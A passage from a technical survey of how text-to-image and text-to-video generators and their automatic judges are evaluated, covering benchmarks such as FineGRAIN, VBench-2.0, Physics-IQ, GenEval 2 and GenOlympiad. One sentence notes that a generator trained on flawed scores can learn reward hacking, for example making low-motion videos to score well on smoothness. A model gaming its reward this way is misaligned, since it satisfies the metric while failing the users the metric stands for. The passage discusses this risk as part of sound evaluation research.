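| Colours of particular objects | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| Abstract concepts | 92 | 85 | 69 |
| Short text | 64 | 48 | 0 |
| Textures of particular objects | 43 | 63 | 23 |
| Negation | 25 | 46 | 46 |
| Counts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 27 | 51 | 40 | 21 |

Flux had by far the best average but did worse than SDXL on negation. With fewer than 30 prompts per failure mode, even a gap of 21 points could be due to chance, so this result justifies a larger test. Likewise, zero successes in 30 tries could still mean a true success rate of up to about 10%.

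These figures also depend on how hard the prompts are. In a separate test of written text, the five models succeeded 52% of the time on average with three tokens (words or pieces of words), 14% with ten and never with fifty. The counting prompts are also hard, such as one that asks for "exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas" on a plate. In Li and colleagues' study of seeds, even the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 sometimes drew four objects of one kind correctly, so the zeros in the table don't mean that newer models can't count at all.

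FineGRAIN also tests whether a VLM can detect each failure. A language model turns the prompt into a neutral question, such as "How many dogs are in this image?" The VLM answers it, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. Hayes and colleagues did not show the VLM the prompt because, for some failure modes, doing so made it more likely to answer that the image was correct. On prompts where some models succeeded and others failed, this method agreed with people 67.4% of the time. VQAScore, which includes the prompt in its question, agreed 57.7% of the time with 0.9 as the passing score.

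Three VLMs had similar accuracy over all the failure modes, from 74.2% to 76.5%. That is only modestly better than failing every image, which would be right about 67% of the time because people judged only about a third of the images correct. The VLMs often overlooked distorted bodies, and they explained one distortion as an optical illusion. Researchers can also search for such failures in VLMs. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a model trained to ask difficult questions found 126 failures in VLMs, compared with 109 for the best alternative.

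### DynEval: harder prompts for stronger models

A fixed list of prompts can be too easy for a strong generator and too hard for a weak one, and in both cases evaluators learn little about how the generator fails. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *DynEval* when they built training data for a new judge model. They sorted 500,000 prompts from real users into three levels of difficulty and 36 generators into three levels of ability, then gave the hardest prompts to the strongest generators.

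A large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, generated questions about each image and scored the answers. Marjit and colleagues kept the 250,000 examples with low scores for their level and used them to train two small judge models to imitate the VLM. The judges generate new questions for every image, some to check whether it matches the prompt and others to check whether each object looks realistic. The larger of the two judges generates about 14 realism questions for an image with up to five objects and about 67 for one with 16 to 20.

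This adapts the test to the generator and the image, but does not use one failure to choose the next prompt. The researchers used no human ratings, so the training data contains only failures that Qwen3-VL detected. Even so, on five of seven benchmarks with public human ratings, the larger judge had the highest rank correlation with those ratings, ranging from 0.49 to 0.80.

Marjit and colleagues used this judge to compare all 36 generators on 1,000 prompts in 42 categories. Even the strongest group had difficulty with counting, people and animals, unusual sizes, camera angles and written text. The categories ranked similarly in difficulty for strong and weak models, which suggests that a failure found in a cheap model is worth checking in an expensive one.

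### The same odd prompts, from 2022 to 2025

In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), Ernest Davis reports on 17 strange requests first tried on DALL-E 2 in September and October 2022. He repeated them with ChatGPT in November 2024 and July 2025. Each time, ChatGPT had three attempts, and Davis explained what was wrong after each failure.

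ChatGPT failed on 11 of the 17 prompts in November 2024 and on four in July 2025. In 2024 it drew a bridge in all three attempts at a violin "with no bridge" and never managed a rabbit with four ears, but in 2025 it got both right at the first attempt. It still failed to draw an aeroplane with eagle's wings instead of its own, and its bicycle without wheels failed because the chain was wrong.

This is a small record kept by one person, and the feedback makes success easier than it would be for a user who tries once. The prompts had also been public for years, so developers could have trained on them. But the reruns show how quickly a list of known failures can go out of date. They also led to the discovery of a new failure. After ChatGPT failed to show both pedals of a bicycle with orange pedals, Davis asked only for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and ChatGPT failed at that too.

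### From found failures to failure rates

The main objection to searching for failures is that it does not measure how often a generator fails. Tong and colleagues' 80% applies to prompts that MultiMon generated to cause failures, and most users write other prompts. FineGRAIN's 51% for Flux is an average that gives 27 kinds of difficult prompt equal weight, so it is not a general success rate either. The same is true of scores on any benchmark of deliberately hard prompts, such as GenOlympiad. If an automatic judge guides the search, some of the failures may be the judge's mistakes, so people need to check them.

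The reply is that a search shows what a rate should be measured for. A random sample of user requests might contain too few negations for anyone to notice a problem with them. Once a search has found the problem, an evaluator can measure it on fresh prompts of that kind and estimate its effect on ordinary use:

overall failure rate = Σ share of requests of kind k × failure rate on kind k

In FineGRAIN, Flux failed on 75% of prompts containing a negation. At that rate, negation would cause failures on 1.5% of all requests if 2% of them contained one, and on 7.5% if 10% did. Both figures are probably too high, because Hayes and colleagues wrote the prompts to be difficult. A better estimate would need a sample of negations from real requests, which usually only the developer has. For the most serious failures, such as harmful images of real people, a single confirmed case can justify a fix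 before anyone has measured the rate.

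## Judging video and sound, from 2024

A video can fail even if every frame would pass as a picture. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) had the generator Runway Gen 3 continue a scene in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. Each frame looked realistic, but as soon as the flame touched the water, a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it. Video evaluators therefore have to check whether objects persist, actions finish and have their usual effects, and events obey physics. If the video has sound, each sound must also fit its source and come at the right moment.

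### Fréchet Video Distance

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) uses the same formula as FID, but its features describe whole clips instead of single images. They come from I3D, a network trained to recognize human actions in short videos.

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, tested how much FVD depends on motion by distorting real videos in two ways. In one set, every frame of a clip had the same warp or blur. In the other, each frame had its own random distortion, so the picture wobbled. Frame quality was nearly the same in both sets, with FIDs that differed by about 1% at most. The wobble raised FVD by 14–18% on four of six video collections, 36% on time-lapse skies and only 3.6% on faces.

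They then removed motion altogether. They generated 16,384 clips with a model called DIGAN, froze each clip on its first frame, and had software choose 2,048 frozen clips that gave a low FVD. The table shows the results for time-lapse skies, with I3D's features and with those of VideoMAE-v2, a newer network that learns mostly from unlabelled video:

| Clips | FVD with I3D | FVD with VideoMAE-v2 |
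|---|---|---|
| Moving, chosen at random | 157 | 175 |
| Frozen, chosen at random | 231 | 408 |
| Frozen, chosen for a low FVD | 116 | 363 |

With I3D, the selected frozen clips scored better than the moving ones. This was the worst result among ten combinations of model and collection. In one other combination, the two kinds of clip scored almost the same, and in the remaining eight the frozen clips scored clearly worse.

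Ge and colleagues blame I3D's training, since a network can learn to recognize "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone, without registering how the musician moves. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) supports this explanation by splitting the distance into parts. For flickering videos, differences in appearance contribute more to the distance than flicker does when the features come from I3D, but less when they come from VideoMAE-v2.

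### VBench and the still-video problem

A single distance also gives developers little idea of what to fix. VBench splits video quality into 16 dimensions, including whether the subject keeps its identity, motion is smooth, the picture flickers and objects are in the right places. Each dimension has its own prompts and scoring method. *VBench++* (2024) extends VBench to videos generated from a starting image.

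Separate scores can still mislead when read alone. Suppose a smoothness test hides every second frame, predicts it as the midpoint between its neighbours and measures the error. A ball falling from rest has dropped 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 units in five successive frames. The midpoint of 0 and 4 is 2, and the midpoint of 4 and 16 is 10, so both predictions are off by 1. A ball that hangs in the air produces no error, so it scores better even if the prompt asked for it to fall. A neural network can predict the hidden frames more accurately, but a still clip remains the easiest to predict. Evaluators therefore need to report how much motion a clip contains as well as how smooth it is.

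### From appearance to physics and anatomy

By 2025, the best generators scored near the top of many of VBench's scales. In *VBench-2.0*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that those scales mostly measured whether a video looked convincing. Their new benchmark has 18 dimensions, each with about 70 prompts, in five groups: human fidelity, creativity, controllability, physics and common sense. The table shows six of the dimensions, with the lowest and highest scores among four generators: Sora, Kling 1.6, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX-1.5.

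| Dimension | How VBench-2.0 checks it | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human anatomy | Detectors trained on 150,000 real and generated frames look for deformed bodies, hands and faces | 60–89% |
| Mechanics | A VLM answers questions about the expected outcome | 62–81% |
| Stable number of objects | An object detector counts them in every frame | 71–76% |
| Actions that have an effect | A VLM checks, for example, whether food shrinks after a bite | 34–39% |
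| Changing attributes | A VLM checks, for example, whether a river turns from blue to brown | 8–24% |
| Complex plots | A VLM describes the video and a language model compares the description with the prompt | 10–12% |

The low score for changing attributes is surprising because these prompts are simple. Zheng and colleagues suspect that captions in the training data rarely describe how an object changes during a clip.

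VBench-2.0 validated its scores by comparing each generator's win rate under the benchmark with its win rate among human annotators, and found close agreement in every dimension. But with four generators, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human one exactly. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether the score for a single video is right.

### Human ratings of physical plausibility

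*VideoPhy* (2024) had people judge whether generated videos matched their prompts and followed everyday physics. Its successor, *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on actions such as juggling, pole-vaulting and bending an object until it breaks. It covers 197 actions with 3,940 prompts, 590 of them for testing.

Three annotators rated each video from 1 to 5 on both questions. They judged the physics without seeing the prompt, because a video can show the wrong scene and still obey the laws of motion. A video passed only if its average rating, rounded to the nearest whole number, was at least 4 on both. Wan2.1-14B did best of the seven generators, with 32.6% of its videos passing, and 21.9% on a harder subset. 23.3% of Sora's videos passed, but only 60 were rated, so its true rate could be about 11 points higher or lower.

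The annotators also marked whether each video followed specific rules, for example that the number of juggled oranges must stay constant. The generators broke about 40% of the rules about conservation of mass or momentum, but fewer than 20% of those about reflection or buoyancy.

### Generated continuations and filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with real ones. They filmed 66 physical experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They performed each experiment twice and recorded it with three cameras, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator gets the first three seconds, or only the last frame of them, and has to produce the next five. Most generators also get a written description that does not reveal the outcome.

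Software marks the pixels that change during the real and generated clips and measures how far the two areas overlap:

spatial overlap = area that moves in both clips / area that moves in either clip

If 100 pixels move in each clip and 50 of them move in both, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Two further measures account for when the movement happens and how much there is at each place. A fourth compares pixel colours directly.

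Two real takes of the same experiment do not match perfectly. Their average spatial overlap was 0.68, compared with 0.20 for the best generator, VideoPoet. Motamed and colleagues scaled the combined score so that a second real take would get 100. VideoPoet got 29.5 and Sora got 10.0.

To measure realism, they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each scene and asked which was generated. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and at least 74.8% of the time for every other generator. Sora was therefore the most realistic generator, although it had the lowest physics score. Across the eight generators, realism and physics had no significant correlation. With so few generators, only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 would have been significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible. In VideoPhy-2, which used many more videos, ratings of physical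 plausibility had a correlation of just 0.09 with an automatic beauty score.

Sora also scored low because it often cut to a new shot or moved the camera, despite instructions to keep the camera still. This changes pixels all over the frame, which lowers the score even if the physics is right. Comparing a video with one real recording can also penalize a different outcome that is physically possible.

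Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark. Of the 198 clips used for testing, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement that was not part of the experiment. They rewrote the prompts to suit each generator, removed the stray movement and changed the formula so that every clip counts equally. The new formula raises scores in general, so the rankings are more informative than the changes in score:

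| Generator | Original benchmark | Corrected benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

### How the newest generators score

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six generators in October 2026 with 600 scenes. For most of its physical dimensions, specialized vision models track each object's position, speed and orientation, and software checks the results against physical laws. The table shows scores out of 100 for videos generated from text:

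| Generator | Match with prompt | Picture quality and smoothness | Geometry | Materials | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 18.1 | 20.5 |
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 50.6 | 16.4 | 24.8 |

Chen and colleagues set the thresholds for the physical scores by hand, so a score of 30 for mechanics and a score of 92 for matching the prompt are not on the same scale. Comparisons within a column are safer. Seedance 2.5 leads Wan 2.1 by 27 points on matching the prompt but by only five on mechanics.

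Other tests found a similar gap. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), which breaks each prompt into questions, Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for objects but at most 0.78 for actions and physics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) gave eight generators 40 controlled tasks, including free fall and melting ice, and found that videos with coherent motion could still fail explicit physical tests.

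The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *RigidBench* (2026) tested eight generators on 100 examples with solid objects. Compared with each generator from another developer, Seedance 2.0 Fast followed the correct path through space more closely on at least 65% of examples. But its frames resembled the reference video less closely on at least 91% of examples, by a standard measure.

### How reliable the automatic judges are

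Bansal and colleagues compared human ratings with the scores of several automatic judges, including VideoScore, a reward model that predicts human ratings of generated video, and a judge they had trained on about 50,000 human annotations. The table gives correlations with human ratings on new prompts:

| Judge | Match with prompt | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPhy-2's own judge | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| VideoCon-Physics, from the first VideoPhy | 0.32 | 0.25 |
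| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| VideoScore | 0.17 | 0.10 |

All four judges were worse at assessing physics than at assessing whether a video matched its prompt, and even the best physics correlation was low. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer VLMs may do better.

A judge can have high accuracy despite this weakness. VideoCon-Physics was right 75.6% of the time about whether a video passed on both questions, but because most videos failed, a judge that rejected everything would have done about as well. F1 score is high only if a judge finds most of the good videos without approving many bad ones, and VideoCon-Physics scored 2.6 out of 100, compared with 51.1 for the newer judge.

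A judge can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Gemini 1.5 Pro often identified the generated video in Motamed and colleagues' test, but its explanations frequently had nothing to do with what the video showed. Some of the disagreement with human ratings comes from the questions rather than the VLMs. When people answered the questions in *Physics Question Scene Graph*, the resulting scores still had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.73 with people's direct ratings.

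Measuring objects directly, as PVBench does, avoids some of these problems, but a tracker can lose an object that changes shape or passes behind another. Chen and colleagues had ten people rate each video in a sample from three generators, with five prompts for each physical dimension. They report general agreement, though the sample for any one dimension is small.

A plausible video may also be useless for a practical task. *Dream.exe* (2026) tested whether robots could carry out the movements in generated videos. Physical plausibility scores had almost no correlation with task success (−0.03).

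These weaknesses matter more when developers train on the scores, because a generator can learn to exploit them (reward hacking). A generator rewarded for smoothness, for example, could learn to produce videos with less motion. Rädsch and colleagues note that developers already use Physics-IQ to guide their work, so an error in the benchmark can affect which methods they adopt.

### Matching sound to picture

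A video's sound can be wrong in its content or its timing. The content is wrong if a dog barks at the exact moment a hammer hits a nail, and the timing is wrong if the sound of the hammer comes half a second late.

To check whether sound and video match in content, researchers often use ImageBind, a network that gives the two comparable embeddings, and compute the cosine similarity, as CLIPScore does for images and text. *JavisDiT++* (2026) uses this measure on JavisBench, a set of 10,140 prompts. To check timing, researchers use another model to estimate the delay between picture and sound. *All modalities are equal, but video is more equal* (2026) reports this delay and separately measures how well the text matches the sound, the text matches the video, and the sound matches the video. If it measured only the last of these, a generator could score well with a sound and a picture that fit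 each other but not the prompt.

Speech needs its own test because small errors in lip movement are easy to notice. *MSAVBench* (2026), which covers videos with several shots, matches speaking faces to voices and scores each segment. For other sounds, it estimates a single delay for the whole video, which cannot describe a clip where the first clap comes too early and the second too late. *VABench* (2025) adds tests of stereo sound, which could detect, for example, a car driving to the right while its engine noise moves left.

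*Beyond Time Shifts* (2026) tested six generators on 185 prompts about physical events and found that older synchronization scores often contradicted human judgement. It attributes this to the scores' rigid matching of low-level signals. For example, a score that pairs bursts of movement with bursts of sound could penalize a correct video of thunder over a still landscape. The paper's own judge ranked Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 highest. A test by a different team would be stronger evidence that this judge is better than the older scores.

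*SyncDPO* (2026) trains a generator to prefer synchronized clips. It also measures picture quality, sound quality and the match with the prompt, which it does not train for, to check that better timing does not make them worse.

### Misalignment or lack of ability

If a user asks for a video of a ball falling normally and the ball floats, the result is misaligned in the broad sense, whatever the cause. The dispute is about whether the generator could have produced the right motion. If so, better prompts or further training on its existing abilities may be enough; otherwise, it probably needs different data or a different design.

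Zheng and colleagues suggest that the main problem may be matching the text to the video. In their tests, three generators that used an external prompt rewriter did fairly well on physics, while Sora, which used its own, did worse. They infer that a good prompt can lead to a plausible result even if the generator does not understand the physics. But the test compared different generators, so the rewriters may not explain the gap. A rewriter may also describe the outcome in the prompt, in which case the language model that rewrote it has solved the physics problem.

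Rädsch and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it changes the prompts for the same generator without revealing the outcome. Under the original scoring, better prompts raised Sora 2 from 12.7 to 25.3. Much of the gain came from less camera movement, so the low score had partly measured a failure to follow instructions. Better prompts helped four other generators less and slightly hurt Wan 2.2. With either set of prompts, no generator in the main tests scored much more than a third as high as a second real take.

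Sora 2 scored 42.8 with the original prompts in October 2025, but 12.7 in April 2026. The April score varied by less than a point between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. An outside tester cannot tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or the software around it, but the April score understates what a system sold as Sora 2 could do in October.

There is also evidence that generators lack the ability to model physics well. In VideoPhy-2, ratings for physics and for matching the prompt had a correlation of only 0.14. In PVBench, generators that follow prompts far better are only slightly better at mechanics. Motamed and colleagues conclude that current generators lack a deep understanding of physics, although some could already continue a scene of paint smearing on glass. They leave open whether training on more video will be enough. Sceptics argue that a model trained only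 on observation cannot learn cause and effect because it never intervenes. Others argue that predicting the next frame well requires learning how objects move.

Repeated sampling could help settle individual cases. If a ball bounces correctly in 30 of 100 videos made with different seeds, the generator can produce the motion but does not do so reliably. If the ball bounces correctly in none of them, the generator's success rate with that prompt is probably below 3%. The tester could then add the outcome to the prompt, for example by stating that the ball bounces to half its original height. A generator that succeeds only when the prompt states the outcome can draw the event but did not predict it. One that still fails may be unable to draw the event, or may not have followed the added instruction, so the tester should also try an equally detailed instruction that involves no physics.

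## Auditing the automatic judges, from 2024

Developers of faithfulness scores usually tested them on images and human ratings they had collected themselves. TIFA, DSG and VQAScore all beat CLIPScore in these tests. In 2024, other researchers began to audit the scores on shared sets of images, and later on images from generators released after the scores.

### Ordering images by their errors

*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) introduced T2IScoreScore, a test of automatic judges that relies on counts of errors instead of human ratings. It has 165 sets, each with one prompt and between 4 and 76 images, which the researchers grouped by their errors. For a prompt describing a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit, one group has no fruit, another has a blue shirt, and a third has both errors. A good score should fall with each added error. The test never compares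 the missing fruit with the blue shirt, because people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

Some of the wrong images come from deliberately wrong prompts, such as one that leaves the teddy bear out of a Christmas scene. Others are stock photographs, and the rest are mistakes generators made on their own. The audit measures ordering by the rank correlation between error count and score, and separation by how little the scores of neighbouring groups overlap, with 100% meaning no overlap. ALIGNScore works like CLIPScore but uses a different network, and VIEScore has a VLM rate the image from 0 to 10.

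| Score | Ordering, all images | Ordering, generators' own mistakes | Separation, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4% | 69.3% | 90.7% |
| ALIGNScore | 73.9% | 62.6% | 92.8% |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9% | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6% | 73.0% | 84.2% |
| VIEScore | 37.8% | 33.2% | 51.8% |

Saxon and colleagues conclude that the scores requiring the most computation are barely better than those that need about a millionth as much. The separation results only weakly support this, because the measure ignores which group scores higher and small groups look separate by chance. If each group has three images and the scores are random numbers, the average separation is still 57%. TIFA and DSG scores can take only a few values, so they often tie, which lowers their separation.

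The ordering results are better evidence. In them, DSG leads CLIPScore by eight points overall and by about four on generators' own mistakes. The true gap may be smaller, because two images with one error each count as tied, and a metric loses credit if it gives them 0.51 and 0.49 instead of the same score. This lowers CLIPScore's results because it hardly ever produces ties.

CLIPScore's good result is compatible with CLIP's failure on Winoground, because CLIP can notice a missing teddy bear without using word order.

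### A higher average without more wins

Zhang and Wan's 2025 audit found that CLIPScore and DSG could rank models differently from one seed to the next, but VQAScore ranked the four models the same way with all three seeds. Their invisible change to the pixels moved VQAScore by only 0.44 points out of 100 on average, though the score for one picture of a green hot rod dropped from 43.85 to 33.49.

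Zhang and Wan also checked how often a model with a higher average score wins on individual prompts. With one seed, the open model PixArt-Sigma averaged 87.16 on VQAScore and SDXL averaged 86.01, a statistically significant difference. Yet PixArt-Sigma had the higher-scoring image for 49% of the 1,000 prompts and SDXL for 50%. PixArt-Sigma's average was higher only because it won by larger margins. Even Stable Diffusion 3, which averaged about 4.5 points more than SDXL, beat it on just 60% of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a lead can be statistically significant but too small for most users to notice.

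### How GenEval drifted

GenEval matched people's judgements on 83% of images in 2023, and developers went on using it for much newer models. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues repeated the human check on eight generators. They used all 553 GenEval prompts, plus rewritten versions for the six models trained with prompt rewriting. Three people judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations. Annotators judged separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, which helped them avoid marking down a faithful image for being ugly. All three gave the same answer for 85.1% of images.

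| Model | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | – | – |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 85.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 82.5% | 92.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
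| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 87.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 82.1% | 96.7% |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human scores for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Papers often report gains of two or three points on this benchmark. The errors also changed the ranking. People ranked Gemini first with either set of prompts, while GenEval ranked it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel and, with rewritten prompts, slightly behind Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

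Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, and attribute it to newer images looking less like the photographs GenEval's object detector was trained on. In one example, Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush in the sky, but the detector labelled it a bird. Toothbrushes in the training photographs tend to be in bathrooms or people's hands.

However, much of the gap would appear even if the detector were no worse on new images. Suppose GenEval still misjudges 17% of images, correct and incorrect alike. If h is the share that people judge correct, then:

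GenEval's score = 0.83 × h + 0.17 × (1 − h)

This gives 45.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 78.4% for Gemini, close to the actual 44.8% and 75.4%. Wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out when about half the images are correct, but when nearly all are correct, almost every mistake is a wrong failure, which lowers the score. GenEval's small error on the old models is therefore not evidence that it judged individual images well.

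Another experiment by Kamath and colleagues is better evidence that judges get worse on newer images. They ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen VLM, released between August 2024 and September 2025, and calculated AUROC separately for each generator's images, because AUROC is unaffected by the share of correct images. Each VLM did well on generators older than itself and increasingly badly on newer ones. This could be because the newer images are unfamiliar to the VLM, or because stronger generators' failures are often near misses, which are harder to detect.

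The audit also showed that GenEval is saturated. With rewritten prompts, people scored the four newest models between 94.8% and 96.7%. With 553 images, chance can move a score in this range by about two points either way, so GenEval can no longer separate these models even with perfect judges. Its automatic scores of 80–87% made it look as though there was still room to improve. Very high automatic scores are also hard to interpret. *RAISE*'s 94% is well above the 82.1% that Gemini's almost faultless images received from GenEval, so part of *RAISE*'s gain may come from images that are easier for the detector to recognize.

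### GenEval 2 and the cost of longer prompts

GenEval 2, which Kamath and colleagues built as a replacement, has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten atoms. Half of its 40 object types are outside the detector's old training categories. The prompts randomly combine the objects with colours, materials, counts up to seven and relations, as in "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". People checked every atom in the images for half of the benchmark.

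The best result was Qwen-Image's with rewritten prompts. It got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Most of that drop is simple accumulation. If each atom is right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, the expected share of fully correct images is:

(1/8) × (0.853³ + 0.853⁴ + … + 0.853¹⁰) = 38.0%

The close match might suggest that combining atoms causes no extra difficulty. Results by prompt length show otherwise. This table compares people's judgements of Gemini's images with the same calculation, using Gemini's atom accuracy of 84.4%:

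| Atoms in prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, people | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Fully correct, if errors were independent | 60% | 51% | 43% | 36% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 18% |

The calculation works up to six atoms and is too optimistic after that. One reason is that longer prompts contain harder atoms. No prompt has more than three kinds of object, so the longer ones need more attributes, counts and relations. Gemini drew 99% of objects correctly but only about 70% of counts and positions. Length itself may also cause errors, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of harder atoms.

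### Soft-TIFA: two ways to average

Soft-TIFA is the score that Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2. It asks a VLM one question per atom, as TIFA does, but uses the probability of the right answer, as VQAScore does. The questions come from the same templates as the prompts, so they cover every atom. For N atoms with probabilities p₁ to p_N, there are two versions:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

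geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the prompt is "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" and the pigs in the picture are standing still. The VLM assigns a probability of 0.95 each to the pigs, their colour and the sheep, 0.9 to the number, and 0.05 to the jumping. The arithmetic mean is 0.76, a fair estimate of how much of the prompt the picture matches. The geometric mean is 0.52, because one low probability lowers it more. A strict grader would give 0 because the picture doesn't match the whole prompt.

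The geometric mean is therefore a compromise rather than an estimate of how many images are fully correct. It gave Gemini 44.6%, while people judged 31.0% of its images correct, and it was also too high for every other model. A single failed atom also lowers the score less as prompts get longer. If the failed atom scores 0.05 and the rest score 0.95, the image scores 0.36 on a three-atom prompt and 0.71 on a ten-atom prompt.

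With Qwen3-VL answering the questions, it ranked images better than its rivals, reaching an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.924 for VQAScore and 0.916 for TIFA. It also lost less accuracy than VQAScore on images from generators newer than the VLM. But with GPT-4o in place of Qwen3-VL, VQAScore was slightly ahead, at 0.912 against 0.906.

These AUROCs overstate how well the scores evaluate images, because they pool easy and hard prompts. Gemini got 58% of the shortest prompts right and 4% of the longest. A score that ignored the picture and ranked images higher when their prompts had fewer atoms would have an AUROC of about 0.75 on Gemini's images. T2IScoreScore avoids this problem by comparing images for the same prompt.

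Soft-TIFA is also only as accurate as its VLM is on each kind of atom. Across the four newest generators, people judged an average of 65.0% of actions, such as jumping and chasing, to be correct, while Soft-TIFA gave actions an average score of 31.4%. A developer who trusted the score would spend too much effort on improving actions.

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) shows that a system can raise its GenEval 2 score without a better generator. The system turns a prompt into a list of conditions, checks each image against the list, and then edits the image or makes a new one, up to 32 times. With it, the geometric Soft-TIFA score of the open model FLUX.2-Klein-9B rose from 34.2% to 71.5%. In a blind test on DrawBench prompts, however, people saw no significant difference in faithfulness between the system's images and those of four alternatives, including the unaided generator.

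DrawBench uses different prompts, so its result doesn't prove that the gain on GenEval 2 is false. But the system relies partly on a VLM from the Qwen3-VL family, as Soft-TIFA does, so the two may miss the same errors. Human ratings of the GenEval 2 images would show how much of the 37-point gain people can see.

### GenOlympiad: drawing the evidence

Even a good VLM often miscounts when someone simply asks it how many objects a crowded picture contains. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, get more reliable answers by making the judge mark what it has found. Their benchmark has 801 prompts that leading models mostly fail. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun. The judging has four steps:

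1. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers easy questions, such as whether the top faces of the dice are visible. A single "no" gives the image a score of zero.
2. For most hard questions, the system draws evidence on the picture. It might put a box around each die, or extend the compass needle with a line and trace the outline of the sun.
3. Gemini checks whether the boxes and lines are in the right place. If not, the system tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit.
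4. Ordinary code counts the boxes, adds up the dice or tests whether the line meets the sun.

To check this method, Hu and colleagues had 41 people answer 365 of the questions, with three people per question. On 117 questions that needed drawn evidence, the judge matched the majority answer 68.4% of the time without the drawings and 91.5% with them. Agreement over all 365 questions was 95.3%.

The judge probably agrees with people less often on whole images than on single questions. It wrongly failed 13 of the 187 answers that people passed, or 7%, and wrongly passed only 4 of the 178 that people failed. If a correct image has to pass five questions and the mistakes are independent, it has a 70% chance of passing them all. Unlike the relaxed score, which gives partial credit, the strict score is the percentage of graded images that pass every question, so it is probably somewhat too low,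 especially for strong models.

| System | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code | 37.5 | 52.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 |

The top two systems are language models that draw the picture by writing code for a web page. Hu and colleagues attribute their ranking to the models' reasoning ability. Writing code also helps, since a program can draw exactly 23 dice with a loop and spell every label correctly, and these models had internet access too. GPT-4.1 rated their pictures less attractive, giving GPT-6 Astra's 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5's.

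Hu and colleagues kept only prompts on which five models did badly. Those five, which include GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, may be at a disadvantage against models not used in the selection. Score differences on particular skills are also uncertain. In a second full run of GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score barely changed, from 14.9 to 14.2, but the score for symbols such as circuit diagrams and sheet music fell from 20.5 to 13.5.

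### Images that the judge cannot grade

GenOlympiad leaves an image out of the score if it can't draw reliable evidence from the image. This happens more often with weak models. Across 25 systems, the share of ungraded images had a rank correlation of −0.92 with the strict score.

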